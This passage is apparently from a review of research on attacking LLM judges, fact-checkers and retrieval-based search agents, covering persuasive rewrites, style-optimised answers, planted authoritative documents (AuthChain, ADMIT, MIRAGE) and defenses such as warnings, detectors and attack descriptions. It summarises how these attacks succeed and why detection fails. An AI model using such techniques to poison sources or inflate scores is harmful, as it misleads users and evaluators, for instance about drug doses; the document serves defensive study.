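With plain explanations, it rejected 17.7% of wrong answers and 4.8% of correct ones. The *z* values are now −0.93 and −1.66, which gives

*d*′ = −0.93 + 1.66 = 0.73 and *c* = ½(−0.93 − 1.66) = −1.30

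The threshold, *c*, fell by 0.77, while the separation between right and wrong, *d*′, rose by only about 0.16. Across all 14 judges, plain explanations lowered *c* by 0.39 on average (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50). The average change in *d*′ was 0.04, and its interval included zero. Reasoning traces and persuasive explanations had similar effects. On average, the explanations made judges more lenient without clearly making them better at telling right from wrong.

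A developer who checked only overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that explanations were nearly harmless. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because accepting more correct answers largely offset accepting more wrong ones.

An attacker will always explain a wrong answer, while the pharmacist on the forum won't bother to explain a correct one. Without explanations on either side, the judges rejected wrong answers 19.1 points more often than correct ones. If only the wrong answers have plain explanations, the same rejection rates give a difference of 6.4 points. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected wrong answers with an explanation less often (17.7%) than correct answers without one (20.7%).

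### Two judges that didn't follow the pattern

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when given explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with plain explanations. Its threshold for accepting answers rose by about the same amount for plain, persuasive and vacuous texts, so it seems to have become a little stricter when given any extra text.

GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection of wrong answers rose from 28.1% to 38.5%, and it also rejected fewer correct answers. Its *d*′, which measures how well it told wrong answers from correct ones, rose by 0.50. But *d*′ also rose by 0.29 with the vacuous texts, which contained no information about the answer. On the everyday photographs, Luna's rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with plain explanations, so its resistance on the main set didn't fully carry over.

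These two exceptions, both proprietary models, are encouraging, as is the difference between open and proprietary models overall. On the main set, the eight open judges lost about 20 points on average, while the other four proprietary judges lost between 4 and 13. Cai and colleagues ran the proprietary judges at each provider's lowest reasoning setting, so more reasoning might well make the strongest models more resistant. But in the one related test, six open models reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers.

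### Telling the judge to be careful

Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions to the judge's instructions on ten of the judges. The table gives the average results with persuasive explanations.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
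| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

On average, the best instruction recovered 6.0 of the 15.8 points lost because of the explanations. Most of that improvement came from two small Gemma models, which gained about 22 points each. The other eight judges gained about 2 points on average, and two of them got slightly worse.

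Warning the judge about bias or persuasion did almost nothing, much as Hwang and colleagues found with mathematics. The instruction to be conservative also made judges reject more correct answers, as a higher threshold would be expected to do. It may still be useful where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as with drug doses, but developers would have to test it on their particular model.

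### An attacker who learns from the scores

In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) built an adaptive attacker, which revises a text after seeing how a judge scored it. Nobody did this in the experiments above. The attacker has no access to the judge's internal workings. It submits an answer, receives a score, makes a stylistic change and resubmits, up to 25 times. An algorithm chooses the kind of change to try next, balancing kinds that have worked before against ones it has hardly tried.

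The attack succeeded in at least 65% of cases against o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and raised the scores they gave by 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers, which were already good, so the experiment measured inflated scores rather than the acceptance of false claims.

Yang and colleagues also compared the attack with simpler methods. The table gives success rates on fact-based questions, where style ought to matter least, as a range across the two benchmarks they used. An attack succeeds if it raises a single answer's score by at least one point or turns a comparison between two answers in the attacker's favour.

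| Method | Answers scored singly | Answers compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite for clarity, no feedback | 64–70% | 33–54% |
| Repeated rewrites for clarity, keeping the best | 78–87% | 50–70% |
| Random stylistic changes, keeping the best | 91–95% | 65–69% |
| Stylistic changes chosen by learning | 96% | 70–77% |

The learning algorithm is the most sophisticated part of the attack, but it added only a few points over random changes. Most of the success came from having a variety of changes to try and a score for picking the best draft. Much as in the earlier filter calculation, the attacker needs enough drafts more than skill.

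Some of the increase may be deserved, because rewriting an answer can make it clearer. Some may be luck, since the highest of 25 noisy scores will usually be higher than the first. But the varied changes generally did better than the repeated rewrites, which had the same chance to benefit from luck.

Yang and colleagues found that answers tuned to one judge succeeded far less often with a judge that the attacker had not queried. The judges had different preferences, some of them opposite. A defender can therefore benefit from keeping scores private and avoiding scorers that outsiders can query freely. But an attacker can still learn something from whether a planted claim appears in the system's answers.

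### Would anyone notice?

Yang and colleagues tested in several ways whether the altered answers could pass as ordinary ones. The final answers averaged above 0.9 on a measure of how similar their meaning was to the originals, where 1 is the maximum. This suggests that they stayed on the same general topic, but the measure can miss changes in detail, since changing "40 mg" to "80 mg" would hardly affect it. GPT-5 rated most kinds of change as leaving the meaning almost intact, but gave one kind only 0.717.

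A prompt injection detector caught all the injected commands that Yang and colleagues used for comparison, but none of their own altered answers. The altered answers contain no commands, so even a good injection filter gives no protection against this attack.

They also asked GPT-4.1 mini to read the judge's explanations and flag those that seemed to focus on style. On both benchmarks, it flagged a slightly higher share of the explanations for unaltered answers than of those for altered ones (80.8% versus 79.5% on one, 6.4% versus 2.8% on the other).

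Statistical correction did no better. Yang and colleagues estimated how much of each score came from simple features such as length and headings, and subtracted that amount. On one benchmark, the altered answers averaged 8.55 before the correction and 8.57 after it, compared with 6.35 for the original answers. Randomly varying the wording of the judge's instructions helped more, cutting the average gain from 3.11 points to 1.77.

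Having another model strip the style from every answer before judging worked best. It lowered the altered answers' scores from 8.55 to 6.67 on one benchmark and from 8.50 to 5.51 on the other, close to the scores of unaltered answers that were also stripped of style. On the second benchmark, it also lowered the unaltered answers' scores, from 6.09 to 5.45. The method removes the unfair advantage of style, but it would leave a false dose in an answer unchanged.

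### Papers about experiments nobody ran

Authors have a strong reason to seek high scores in peer review. When Yang and colleagues tried their attack on an automated reviewing benchmark, the average score given by Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 5.28 to 7.44. The average given by o3-mini, which started higher, rose only from 7.43 to 7.67.

In *BadScientist* (October 2025), an AI system wrote papers that presented fabricated results as real, and other language models reviewed them. The highest acceptance rate in the study was 82%, but a competent reviewer should accept almost none of these papers.

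The reviewers often raised concerns about the integrity of a paper and then gave it a score high enough for acceptance. A human editor who read the whole review might stop the paper, but an automated system that uses only the score would let it through. Most of the credibility defenses described earlier pass on only a number or a label.

Asking reviewers explicitly whether a paper is fabricated, and rejecting it if they say yes, would do little to help. The mitigations tested in *BadScientist* brought only marginal improvement, and accuracy at detecting fabricated papers was barely better than chance. At that accuracy, rejecting every suspected paper would throw out genuine work almost as readily as fabrications. Asking the authors for their data and code would give a much better chance of finding out which experiments had taken place.

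## Attacks on fact-checkers and search agents

A fact-checker or search agent should be harder to fool than a judge that only reads a text, because it can compare a claim with evidence. An attacker can still reword the claim so that the evidence no longer seems to apply, or plant false evidence beside the true evidence. In tests, both attacks often work, though their success rates depend heavily on what the attacker can find out and how much of the evidence is false.

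### Rewording a claim without changing its facts

An automated fact-checker usually has a retriever that finds evidence and a classifier that decides whether the evidence supports the claim. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker rewrites the claim persuasively. They took true and false claims from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a similar dataset with longer claims and more evidence for each. They instructed a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rewrite every claim using each of 23 persuasion techniques, such as a slogan or an appeal to authority, without adding facts or changing the length much.

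Persuasive rewriting can easily change what a claim says, so the researchers checked 30 rewritten claims for each technique. An annotator read each one alongside the correct evidence, without seeing the original claim, and marked it true, false or impossible to verify. The researchers dropped eight techniques for which 80% or fewer of the claims kept their original label, including appeals to fear, which nearly always made a factual claim impossible to verify. With the remaining 15 techniques, 90% of the checked claims kept their label, 8% became unverifiable and fewer than 2% switched between true and false.

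They then simulated two attackers. The random attacker is static and picks a technique without regard to the fact-checker. The worst-case attacker is adaptive and queries the classifier to see how likely each of the 15 versions is to get the wrong verdict, then submits the most likely one. The table gives accuracy on FEVER when the classifier also had the correct evidence.

| Classifier | Original claims | Random technique | Worst version of each claim |
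|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 94.3% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.3% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.4% | 76.0% | 15.0% |

On FEVEROUS, a randomly chosen attack technique lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 16.8 points, and the worst-case attacker reduced it to between 21.6% and 35.4%, below the 50% a coin toss would get. Neutral paraphrases of the FEVER claims lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 points, so rewording alone doesn't explain the drops. Training on these datasets doesn't explain them either, because a Llama-3-8B without that training did about as badly.

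However, these figures combine two kinds of error that matter very differently to an attacker. The next table separates them for RoBERTa on FEVER and includes only claims that the model had judged correctly before they were rewritten.

| Condition | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Random technique, no evidence | 30.6% | 21.7% |
| Random technique, correct evidence | 7.0% | 39.2% |
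| Worst version, correct evidence | 75.9% | 100.0% |

Evidence therefore protected well against a careless attacker who wanted a false claim accepted. Random techniques lowered accuracy mostly by making true claims sound like propaganda, which led the classifier to reject them. This would still help an attacker who wanted to discredit a true claim, and it would hurt honest people who write heatedly.

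The worst-case results probably overstate the danger somewhat. If each version has an independent 10% chance of no longer fitting its original label, about 79% of claims will have at least one such version among the 15, and the worst-case attacker can choose it. The classifier also had to answer "true" or "false", so it had no right answer for a claim that had become unverifiable. Altered claims may account for a good part of the 75.9%, but not all of it, since the attack succeeded on practically every true claim. The dataset also contains some errors. One of the ten successful attacks that Leite and colleagues print is a claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record. FEVER labels this claim false, although the evidence printed beside it supports it.

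### Vague claims and missing evidence

The most effective technique was obfuscation, which replaces specific words with vague ones. Even with the correct evidence, RoBERTa accepted 38% of obfuscated false claims on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS. For example, a false claim that the Malaysian plover's eggs take 50 days to hatch became a claim that "the species" incubates them for about a month and a half. The evidence gives about 30 days, so the new claim is still false, but the classifier has to convert months to days to detect that.

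The rewritten claim also no longer names the bird, which makes the evidence harder to find. Leite and colleagues found that obfuscation lowered the share of the correct evidence that appeared in the top five results. The drop was 53 to 56 percentage points for BM25, a retriever that matches words, and 42 to 45 points for Contriever, which compares meanings. A fact-checker that has to find its own evidence would often have nothing relevant to compare the claim with.

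Appeals to authority, which are closer to the credibility cues discussed earlier, were much less effective as attacks. RoBERTa accepted 35% of false FEVER claims that invoked an authority when it had no evidence, but only 7% when it had evidence. On FEVEROUS, the rate fell from 40% to 4%. This technique also barely affected retrieval, because the claims kept the names and numbers needed for a search.

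However, vague wording is less likely to produce an exact answer such as 80 mg. The classifiers were also small. A frontier model could probably convert a month and a half into days easily, but it would still need to be told which bird the claim was about.

### One planted document with borrowed authority

The attacker in those tests could change the claim but not the evidence. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that adds one poisoned document for each question. The document links every part of the question to a false answer, so that it reads as a complete chain of evidence. It also attributes the answer to a respected institution and gives a recent date.

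The tests used 100 questions from each of three datasets, and the system retrieved five documents per question. On average, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on HotpotQA, 82% on MS-MARCO and 78% on Natural Questions across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. With a single document, the older PoisonedRAG attack averaged between 45% and 60%. An attempt counted as a success if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output, so the rates may include responses that mentioned the false answer only to reject it.

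A second experiment, using 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, comes closer to isolating the effect of claimed authority. The researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one in real documents, then made a second version of each with added statements of authority. They mixed the false documents with correct ones in different proportions. The table shows how often the model gave the wrong answer, first with the plain false documents and then with the authoritative ones.

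| Share of documents that were correct | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 37.6% → 71.7% | 41.1% → 55.4% | 17.9% → 55.5% |
| Two thirds | 14.5% → 52.1% | 16.2% → 40.2% | 7.6% → 43.5% |
| Three quarters | 7.6% → 47.0% | 16.8% → 42.9% | 2.5% → 46.1% |

GPT-4o almost never gave the wrong answer when three quarters of the documents were correct and the rest were plain false ones. Making the false documents sound authoritative raised its error rate to nearly half, even though it could very likely have answered correctly without any documents.

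This is a much larger effect than a senior clinician's endorsement had in the medical study. But besides naming an institution, the added text was tailored to the question, gave a recent date, and repeated the false answer. A recent date can be a good reason to prefer a document to one's memory, and Schuster and colleagues found that models also respond to repetition. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of these cues, and the institution's name may account for only part of it.

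*One Shot Dominance* also tested two existing defenses. InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents lead to its answer, and AstuteRAG compares the documents with the model's own knowledge. Averaged over the six models, AuthChain succeeded in 39% to 46% of cases against InstructRAG, depending on the dataset, and in 29% to 41% against AstuteRAG. The older PoisonedRAG attack succeeded in only 8% to 16% of cases against AstuteRAG, so a developer who had tested that defense only against PoisonedRAG would have underestimated AuthChain's success rate by a factor of two or three.

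### Planted evidence for a fact-checker

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, combined the two settings by planting false passages in a fact-checker's evidence. Their attacker is adaptive in a limited way, because it can't query the real system but revises each passage against a stand-in. They tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 100 claims from each of four datasets, covering general knowledge, science, health and climate. They counted an attack as successful only if it flipped the verdict between "supported" and "refuted", not if it changed the verdict to "not enough information".

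They report an average success rate of 86%, but they planted five passages in a system that retrieves only five, which leaves almost no room for true evidence. The table shows how much the rate depends on the mixture of planted and true passages. The first two rows are averages of their results for individual models.

| Passages planted and retrieved | Open-weight models | Commercial models | Reasoning models |
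|---|---|---|---|
| 1 planted, 10 retrieved | 56% | 39% | 50% |
| 5 planted, 10 retrieved | 81% | 69% | 71% |
| 5 planted, 5 retrieved | 90% | 84% | 86% |

A single false passage among nine genuine ones still changed the verdict about half the time. More genuine evidence didn't help, as one planted passage succeeded 46% of the time on average when the system retrieved five passages and 50% when it retrieved ten.

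Wu and colleagues state that reasoning models were more vulnerable than other models. Their results support this for the commercial models but not for the open-weight ones. The reasoning models were o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which differ from the others in much more than reasoning. o1-mini changed its verdict more often than GPT-4o with one planted passage among ten (48% versus 38%), but less often with five (63% versus 68%). The safer conclusion is that reasoning did not reliably protect these early models.

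In one of their examples, the claim being checked is that Florida is the only state bordering both the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic. The planted passage describes an official correction saying that Alabama reaches the Atlantic through a newly identified waterway. Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini both changed their verdicts to "refuted". But o1-mini's explanation rejects the Alabama story and agrees that only Florida borders both, so its verdict seems to apply to the Alabama story instead of the original claim.

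When five of the ten passages were planted, GPT-4o changed its verdict on 52% of the FEVER claims for which its memory, the genuine evidence and the dataset's label all agreed. The rate was 75% where its memory and the genuine evidence conflicted, and 98% where neither could settle the claim. These results are the most direct support so far for the suggestion that misleading text has the most influence where a model has the least knowledge.

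Wu and colleagues also tried to detect the planted passages from their text alone. They gave 500 planted and 500 genuine passages from each dataset to FakeWatch, a fake-news classifier trained on news articles, and it labeled nearly all the planted ones as real. Perplexity, which measures how unnatural a text looks to a language model, did worse than guessing (AUC 0.23) because the planted passages usually looked more natural than the genuine ones.

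For 41 of 100 FEVER claims, the first draft of the passage fooled the stand-in fact-checker. Within five drafts, that number rose to 65. Those 65 passages cost an average of 1.3 cents each.

The attack also worked in another test, where the fact-checker was a ReAct agent that ran its own searches. With one planted passage per claim, the attack succeeded in 37% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset. With five, it succeeded in 88% to 94%.

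### An invented web with one false article

On the real web, it is hard to know which pages are false or what a model remembers from training. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, avoided both problems by using GPT-5 to generate four fictional worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites, with made-up laws, companies and court cases. They wrote questions about these worlds and removed any that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

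An agent could run searches and open any article. Each search returned ten results, each with a title, snippet and domain. The agent had up to 100 rounds, far more than it needed. In the prompt, Shah and Ozgur warned the agent that some articles might contain errors or fabrications and told it to compare several sources. In the adversarial condition, they placed one false article at the top of the first search's results and left all the true articles available. Every model tried each question ten times in each condition.

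| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition, so their results give no information about the attack. Oddly, o4-mini did much worse than GPT-4o, perhaps because the set-up suited some models badly.

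The agents hardly reacted to the conflicting evidence. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. The models also remained confident in their answers as their accuracy fell.

In the worked example, the question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. Four true articles give $2.5 million. The false one gives $8.7 million, cites a made-up compliance review, and attributes the lower figure to an old draft. GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. More searching would have helped GPT-4o, but in some attempts GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the same wrong answer.

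People did far better with the same search tool, answering 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. This shows that a careful reader could find the answers, and Shah and Ozgur present it only as a check of that. The result is weaker evidence of how much better people are than models, because the sample was 50 questions from one world. The participants also knew that the world was synthetic and that some articles might be plausible but false. Each question came up in both conditions, so anyone who saw it twice may have remembered the true answer.

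### Rank, wording or a direct answer

Unlike the true articles, the false one came first in the results and contained details that readers associate with careful work, such as exact figures and a named study. Shah and Ozgur compared a search that returned this article in first place with one that didn't return it, so the fall from 65.1% to 18.2% is the combined effect of the article's position and content.

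They hypothesize that the agents relied too much on the top result, but leave testing this to later work. Such a test would move the same article to fifth or tenth place. If it did as much damage in tenth place as in first, rank would hardly matter. The test would also put a crude version of the article in first place, where equal damage would mean that the credible detail hardly matters.

Some of the wording in the worked example also looks suspect. The article appears on a low-credibility site, under a headline offering to reveal what the Treasury doesn't want readers to know. A credibility scorer might well have marked it down for that, but the experiment didn't include one, so it can't show whether a scorer would have protected the agents.

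Another possible explanation, unrelated to rank or credibility, is that the false article answered the question directly. Shah and Ozgur designed the worlds so that an agent would generally have to combine several articles to answer a question, but they wrote each false article for its particular question. Wan and colleagues found that relevance to the question swayed models more than any stylistic cue, which may partly explain the result here. The false article also rebutted the true figure in advance, which gave the agent a reason to dismiss every later source that repeated it.

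AuthChain's second experiment is some evidence that wording itself matters, because the false documents became far more persuasive when their text changed, even though the proportion of correct documents stayed the same. But that experiment used a different task and older models, so it doesn't establish how much of GPT-5's 47-point loss came from wording. The later discussion of external signals covers how far a defender can rely on rank.

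### Newer models

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested newer models on a similar problem by adding one misleading document to the material a research agent searches. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, at 26.0%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5 fell to 1.0%. The four models that did well without the misleading document switched to its false value on between 73% and 98% of the tasks they had solved.

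GPT-5.4 found the correct information in all 100 tasks, with or without the misleading document, so its searches weren't the problem. It searched less when the document was there, an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1, presumably because the document seemed to answer the question. MiroFlow, a different agent framework, started lower and fell from 70.0% to 22.0%.

These results suggest that better search skills don't automatically make a newer model better at choosing between sources. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy without the misleading document, but when it was present, MiMo adopted the false value in 96% of the tasks it had solved and GPT-5.4 in 80%. The results don't show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5, because the tasks and documents were different.

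Something similar happens when the false statement comes from the user. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked chatbots multiple-choice questions about recent news. Four frontier models answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly. When the question itself contained a false claim, Grok 4 got 70% right, but GPT-5 got only 19%, barely more than the 17% expected from guessing among six options. Nobody had manipulated a web page or its ranking. Some apparent misplaced trust in sources may therefore come from a more general tendency to treat claims in the input as true, which a better credibility score for web pages wouldn't correct.

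## Repairs that still rely on reading the text

In the DRNOISE tests, GPT-5.4 usually found the right page but relied on the wrong one. A developer whose agent does this will probably try to make the model read more critically. They can warn the model, describe known tricks, train a detector, rewrite documents in a neutral style, or switch to a stronger model. With all of these repairs, the attacker still writes the text that the model has to judge.

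### Warnings and detection prompts

In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026; first released December 2025) tested several such repairs against a single attack. The attacker plants one document without knowing what users will ask or which models the system uses. To prepare it, the attacker tests drafts on stand-in models and revises them for up to 20 rounds.

In the main test on biomedical questions, the planted document reached the top five results in 75.7% of trials. When it did, GPT-4o mini gave the false answer 78.3% of the time, so the attack succeeded in about 59% of all trials. The table shows that three defenses changed the 78.3% rate only slightly.

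| Defense | False answers when the system retrieved the planted document |
|---|---|
| None | 78.3% |
| Reword the user's question | 75.1% |
| Reword the retrieved documents | 74.4% |
| Add a warning to the model's instructions | 73.1% |

The warning was an instruction to ignore commands inside documents, be wary of strange formatting, and prefer documents consistent with themselves and with well-established facts. A well-written false document contains no commands or strange formatting and is internally consistent. Only comparison with established facts could expose it, and only if the model has learned those facts. One-sentence warnings about persuasion barely helped multimodal judges either.

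Chen, He and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as a detector, asking it whether each document was adversarial. It flagged no honest documents, but it caught only 2.6% of MIRAGE's. It caught 86.4% of the documents from an older attack that swaps in odd words to make a document match the question. It also caught every document from two other attacks that produce unnatural text, but those attacks hardly worked, since the retriever selected their documents in fewer than 1% of trials.

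MIRAGE's attacker never saw the detector's verdicts, so the test did not cover adaptive attackers. The detector also missed 98.9% of the documents from PoisonedRAG, an attack that isn't specifically designed to produce natural-looking text. A stricter detector would probably catch more, but it would also flag some legitimate documents. Nasr and colleagues found that detectors for jailbreaks and injected instructions failed against adaptive attackers despite having done well on fixed tests, although they could still block some unsophisticated attempts.

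### Rewriting documents before the model reads them

Rewording a document can break up a strange string of words or remove a calm, authoritative tone. But the rewriter has to preserve the meaning, including the false claim. In the MIRAGE tests, rewording even helped the older attack that swaps in odd words. Its success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.6%, perhaps because the rewriter made its awkward text readable.

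Stripping the style from answers worked better for the LLM judges that Yang and colleagues tested, but the problem there was that style inflated the scores. A rewriter could remove the hedge and the clinical tone from the melvoridine summary, but that would leave the citation "Hartmann et al., 2023; n = 412". Keeping the citation preserves the invented trial, while removing all references from every document also removes the real ones, which readers could otherwise look up.

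### Training a detector to ignore style

Researchers tried to train style out of fake-news detectors soon after language models made restyling easy. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) had a language model rewrite real news in the style of the tabloid National Enquirer and fake news in the style of CNN. The rewriting lowered the F1 scores of all 13 detectors they tested on three collections of articles, by up to 38 points. F1 combines the share of target articles a detector finds with how often its labels are right. RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, fell from 82.1 to 52.5 on one collection.

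Their repair, SheepDog, trains the detector on several versions of each article. A language model writes one version in a sober tone and one in a sensational tone, and the training penalizes the detector for judging them differently:

*L* = ½[KL(*y*ᵣ, *y*) + KL(*y*ₛ, *y*)]

Here *y* is the detector's predicted probabilities of "real" and "fake" for the original article, and *y*ᵣ and *y*ₛ are its predictions for the sober and sensational versions. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the penalty is zero when all three predictions agree. A separate term trains the detector to classify the original correctly. Wu, Guo and Hooi report that SheepDog was much more robust to restyling than earlier detectors.

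SheepDog should give the melvoridine forum post and clinical summary the same verdict, but that verdict may be wrong, because a detector without information about the correct dose may accept both. SheepDog is also trained on a language model's reasons for calling articles fake, such as a lack of credible sources, and an attacker can invent sources.

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026), which shares an author with the SheepDog study, tested what happens when an attacker does this. GPT-4.1 wrote false claims based on real news articles, then fabricated supporting evidence. It checked each piece of evidence for obvious conflicts with known facts and revised it over several rounds. Seven other models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

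The refined evidence raised the ratings by 93% on average. GPT-5's average rating for the most subtly false claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91. Some of that rise is reasonable, because a reader with nothing else to go on should believe a claim more after seeing evidence for it. Human experts also judged 89.5% of the evidence credible. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the limits of judging from text than of a weakness specific to language models.

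Wan, Wu and colleagues also propose Deceptive Intent Shielding, in which another model reads the evidence first, infers what its author is trying to achieve, and warns the model that rates it. They report that this consistently reduced the effect of the false evidence. But the first model can infer intent only from the text, and an attacker can write the text to hide it. Honest authors often want to persuade people too, as when a health agency publishes a leaflet about overdoses.

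### Describing known attacks to a search agent

A developer who knows how attackers work can write a more specific warning. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (November 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues gave search agents detailed descriptions of attacks and then let the attacker respond. They tested five models on 100 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Each search returned five pages from a collection of 197 million, and a forged page written for the question had to rank high enough to be one of them.

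The attacker was a language model with up to ten strategies written in plain language. In each of three rounds, it compared successful attempts with failed ones, rewrote its strategies accordingly, and kept those that did best on 20 training questions.

Each round had two conditions. The "Evo" condition tested the new attacks against the previous round's defense. The first round had no earlier defense, so the agents had no description of any attack. In the "Sync" condition, the agent's instructions described the current attacks and the kinds of question they worked on. Wang and colleagues also tested AuthChain, the older attack that uses borrowed authority. They don't say what Evo means for an attack that never changes, but presumably the agent had a description of AuthChain only under Sync.

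An LLM judge read each agent's full reasoning and recorded whether the agent had used the forged page as evidence or had refused to answer because it couldn't resolve a contradiction. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct and the agent had done neither. Two people and two other models checked 100 of the judge's labels and agreed with 96 or 97 of them.

On HotpotQA, describing AuthChain reduced the share of questions on which GLM-5.1 adopted the forged page from 28% to 5% and raised its accuracy from 66% to 89%, close to the 92% it achieved with no attack. For Qwen-Turbo, that share fell only from 58% to 44%. The next table averages the results for all five models on all three datasets.

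| Attack | Accurate | Adopted the forged page | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain, Evo | 41% | 51% | 5% |
| AuthChain, Sync | 56% | 24% | 14% |
| New attacks, round 1, Evo | 20% | 27% | 48% |
| New attacks, round 1, Sync | 33% | 17% | 44% |
| New attacks, round 3, Sync | 29% | 17% | 48% |

The descriptions clearly helped, but accuracy stayed far below the 82% that the agents averaged with no attack. The new attacks mostly lowered accuracy by leaving the agents unable to answer, whereas AuthChain mostly worked by getting them to accept the false page.

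Sync favors the defense, because a real developer seldom has the attacker's current list of strategies. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the agents a description of the initial strategies and didn't update it. Accuracy was lower in the third round than in the first in all seven settings tested. For Qwen3-Max on HotpotQA, it fell from 25% to 15%. In one example from the main experiment, an agent recognized the type of attack but still accepted a false detail, because the attacker had left most of the page accurate and changed something less noticeable.

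The models ran with their step-by-step thinking mode turned off, so they might do better in normal use. With 100 questions per setting, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

### What suspicion costs

Describing an attack to an agent makes it doubt every page that fits the description, including honest ones. For example, some of the strategies imitated official registry entries. If a health assistant knows this and finds one registry-style page giving 40 mg for melvoridine and another giving 80 mg, it has reason to doubt both. It may then refuse to answer, even though one is the real label.

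In the first round on HotpotQA, describing the attacks to DeepSeek-V3.2 cut its adoption of the false page from 24% to 7%, but refusals rose from 65% to 82% and accuracy stayed at 11%. In effect, the agent didn't answer the questions on which it stopped adopting the false page. With the AuthChain attack on MuSiQue questions, adoption fell from 44% to 27%, refusals rose from 10% to 31%, and accuracy slipped from 44% to 41%.

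The new attacks caused many of the refusals before the agents had received any warning, because the attacker counted a refusal as a success and kept strategies that caused one. A refusal doesn't help an attacker who wants an assistant to recommend 80 mg, but it may be as useful as a false answer to one who wants to suppress a true answer, such as a report of a product's side effects.

For drug doses, a refusal is usually better than a wrong answer, but the value of a warning also depends on how many ordinary questions it makes the agent refuse. Suppose that attackers target 1% of questions, that an agent that adopts a false page always answers wrongly, and that a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a refusal. Of 10,000 questions, attackers then target 100. With DeepSeek's results on MuSiQue, the warning prevents 17 wrong answers and adds 21 refusals, a net benefit equal to avoiding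 149 refusals. If it also makes the agent refuse 150 or more of the other 9,900 questions, about 1.5%, it does more harm than good. Developers therefore need to test the warning on ordinary questions as well as attacked ones.

### The case for using them anyway

These repairs require few resources, and many attackers are careless. A detector that catches 86% of the documents from a working attack without flagging any honest ones is worth running, even if it misses almost everything from a better attack. Adding a description of AuthChain more than halved the attack's average adoption rate, and a developer who finds a new attack in the system's logs can add a description of it the same day. Attackers then have a reason to keep changing their methods, which takes effort.

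The new attacks also took much more computation than planting a single false page. Wang and colleagues' experiments used about 99 million tokens and 23 hours for each combination of model and dataset. An attacker would need less, because those figures include running the agents and measuring the results, and a successful strategy can be reused on many questions. But planting an untested page takes almost no effort, and some attackers will give up if that stops working.

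Some models also benefit far more than others. After three rounds, with an up-to-date description of the attacks, GLM-5.1 answered 82% of HotpotQA questions accurately, only ten points below its result with no attack. It adopted the forged page on 2% of questions and refused to answer 12%. Under the same conditions, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 13% of the questions accurately. If most future models resemble GLM-5.1, describing known attacks could become a very useful defense, at least for questions like those in HotpotQA.

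### Whether stronger models will be enough

A stronger model encodes more facts, so it should detect more false claims. It may also detect inconsistencies that a weaker model misses, and make better use of a warning. The 2026 evidence on model size and susceptibility gives this argument some support.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families false statements about well-known facts. The statements took 19 forms, ranging from plain assertion to appeal to authority. Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted them less often, but the instruction-tuned Qwen models did not improve with size. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested models on images paired with false text. Larger models generally resisted the text better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o resisted repeated persuasion well. *Assessing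 and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of legal decisions, cites earlier work that also found larger models and reasoning models more resistant.

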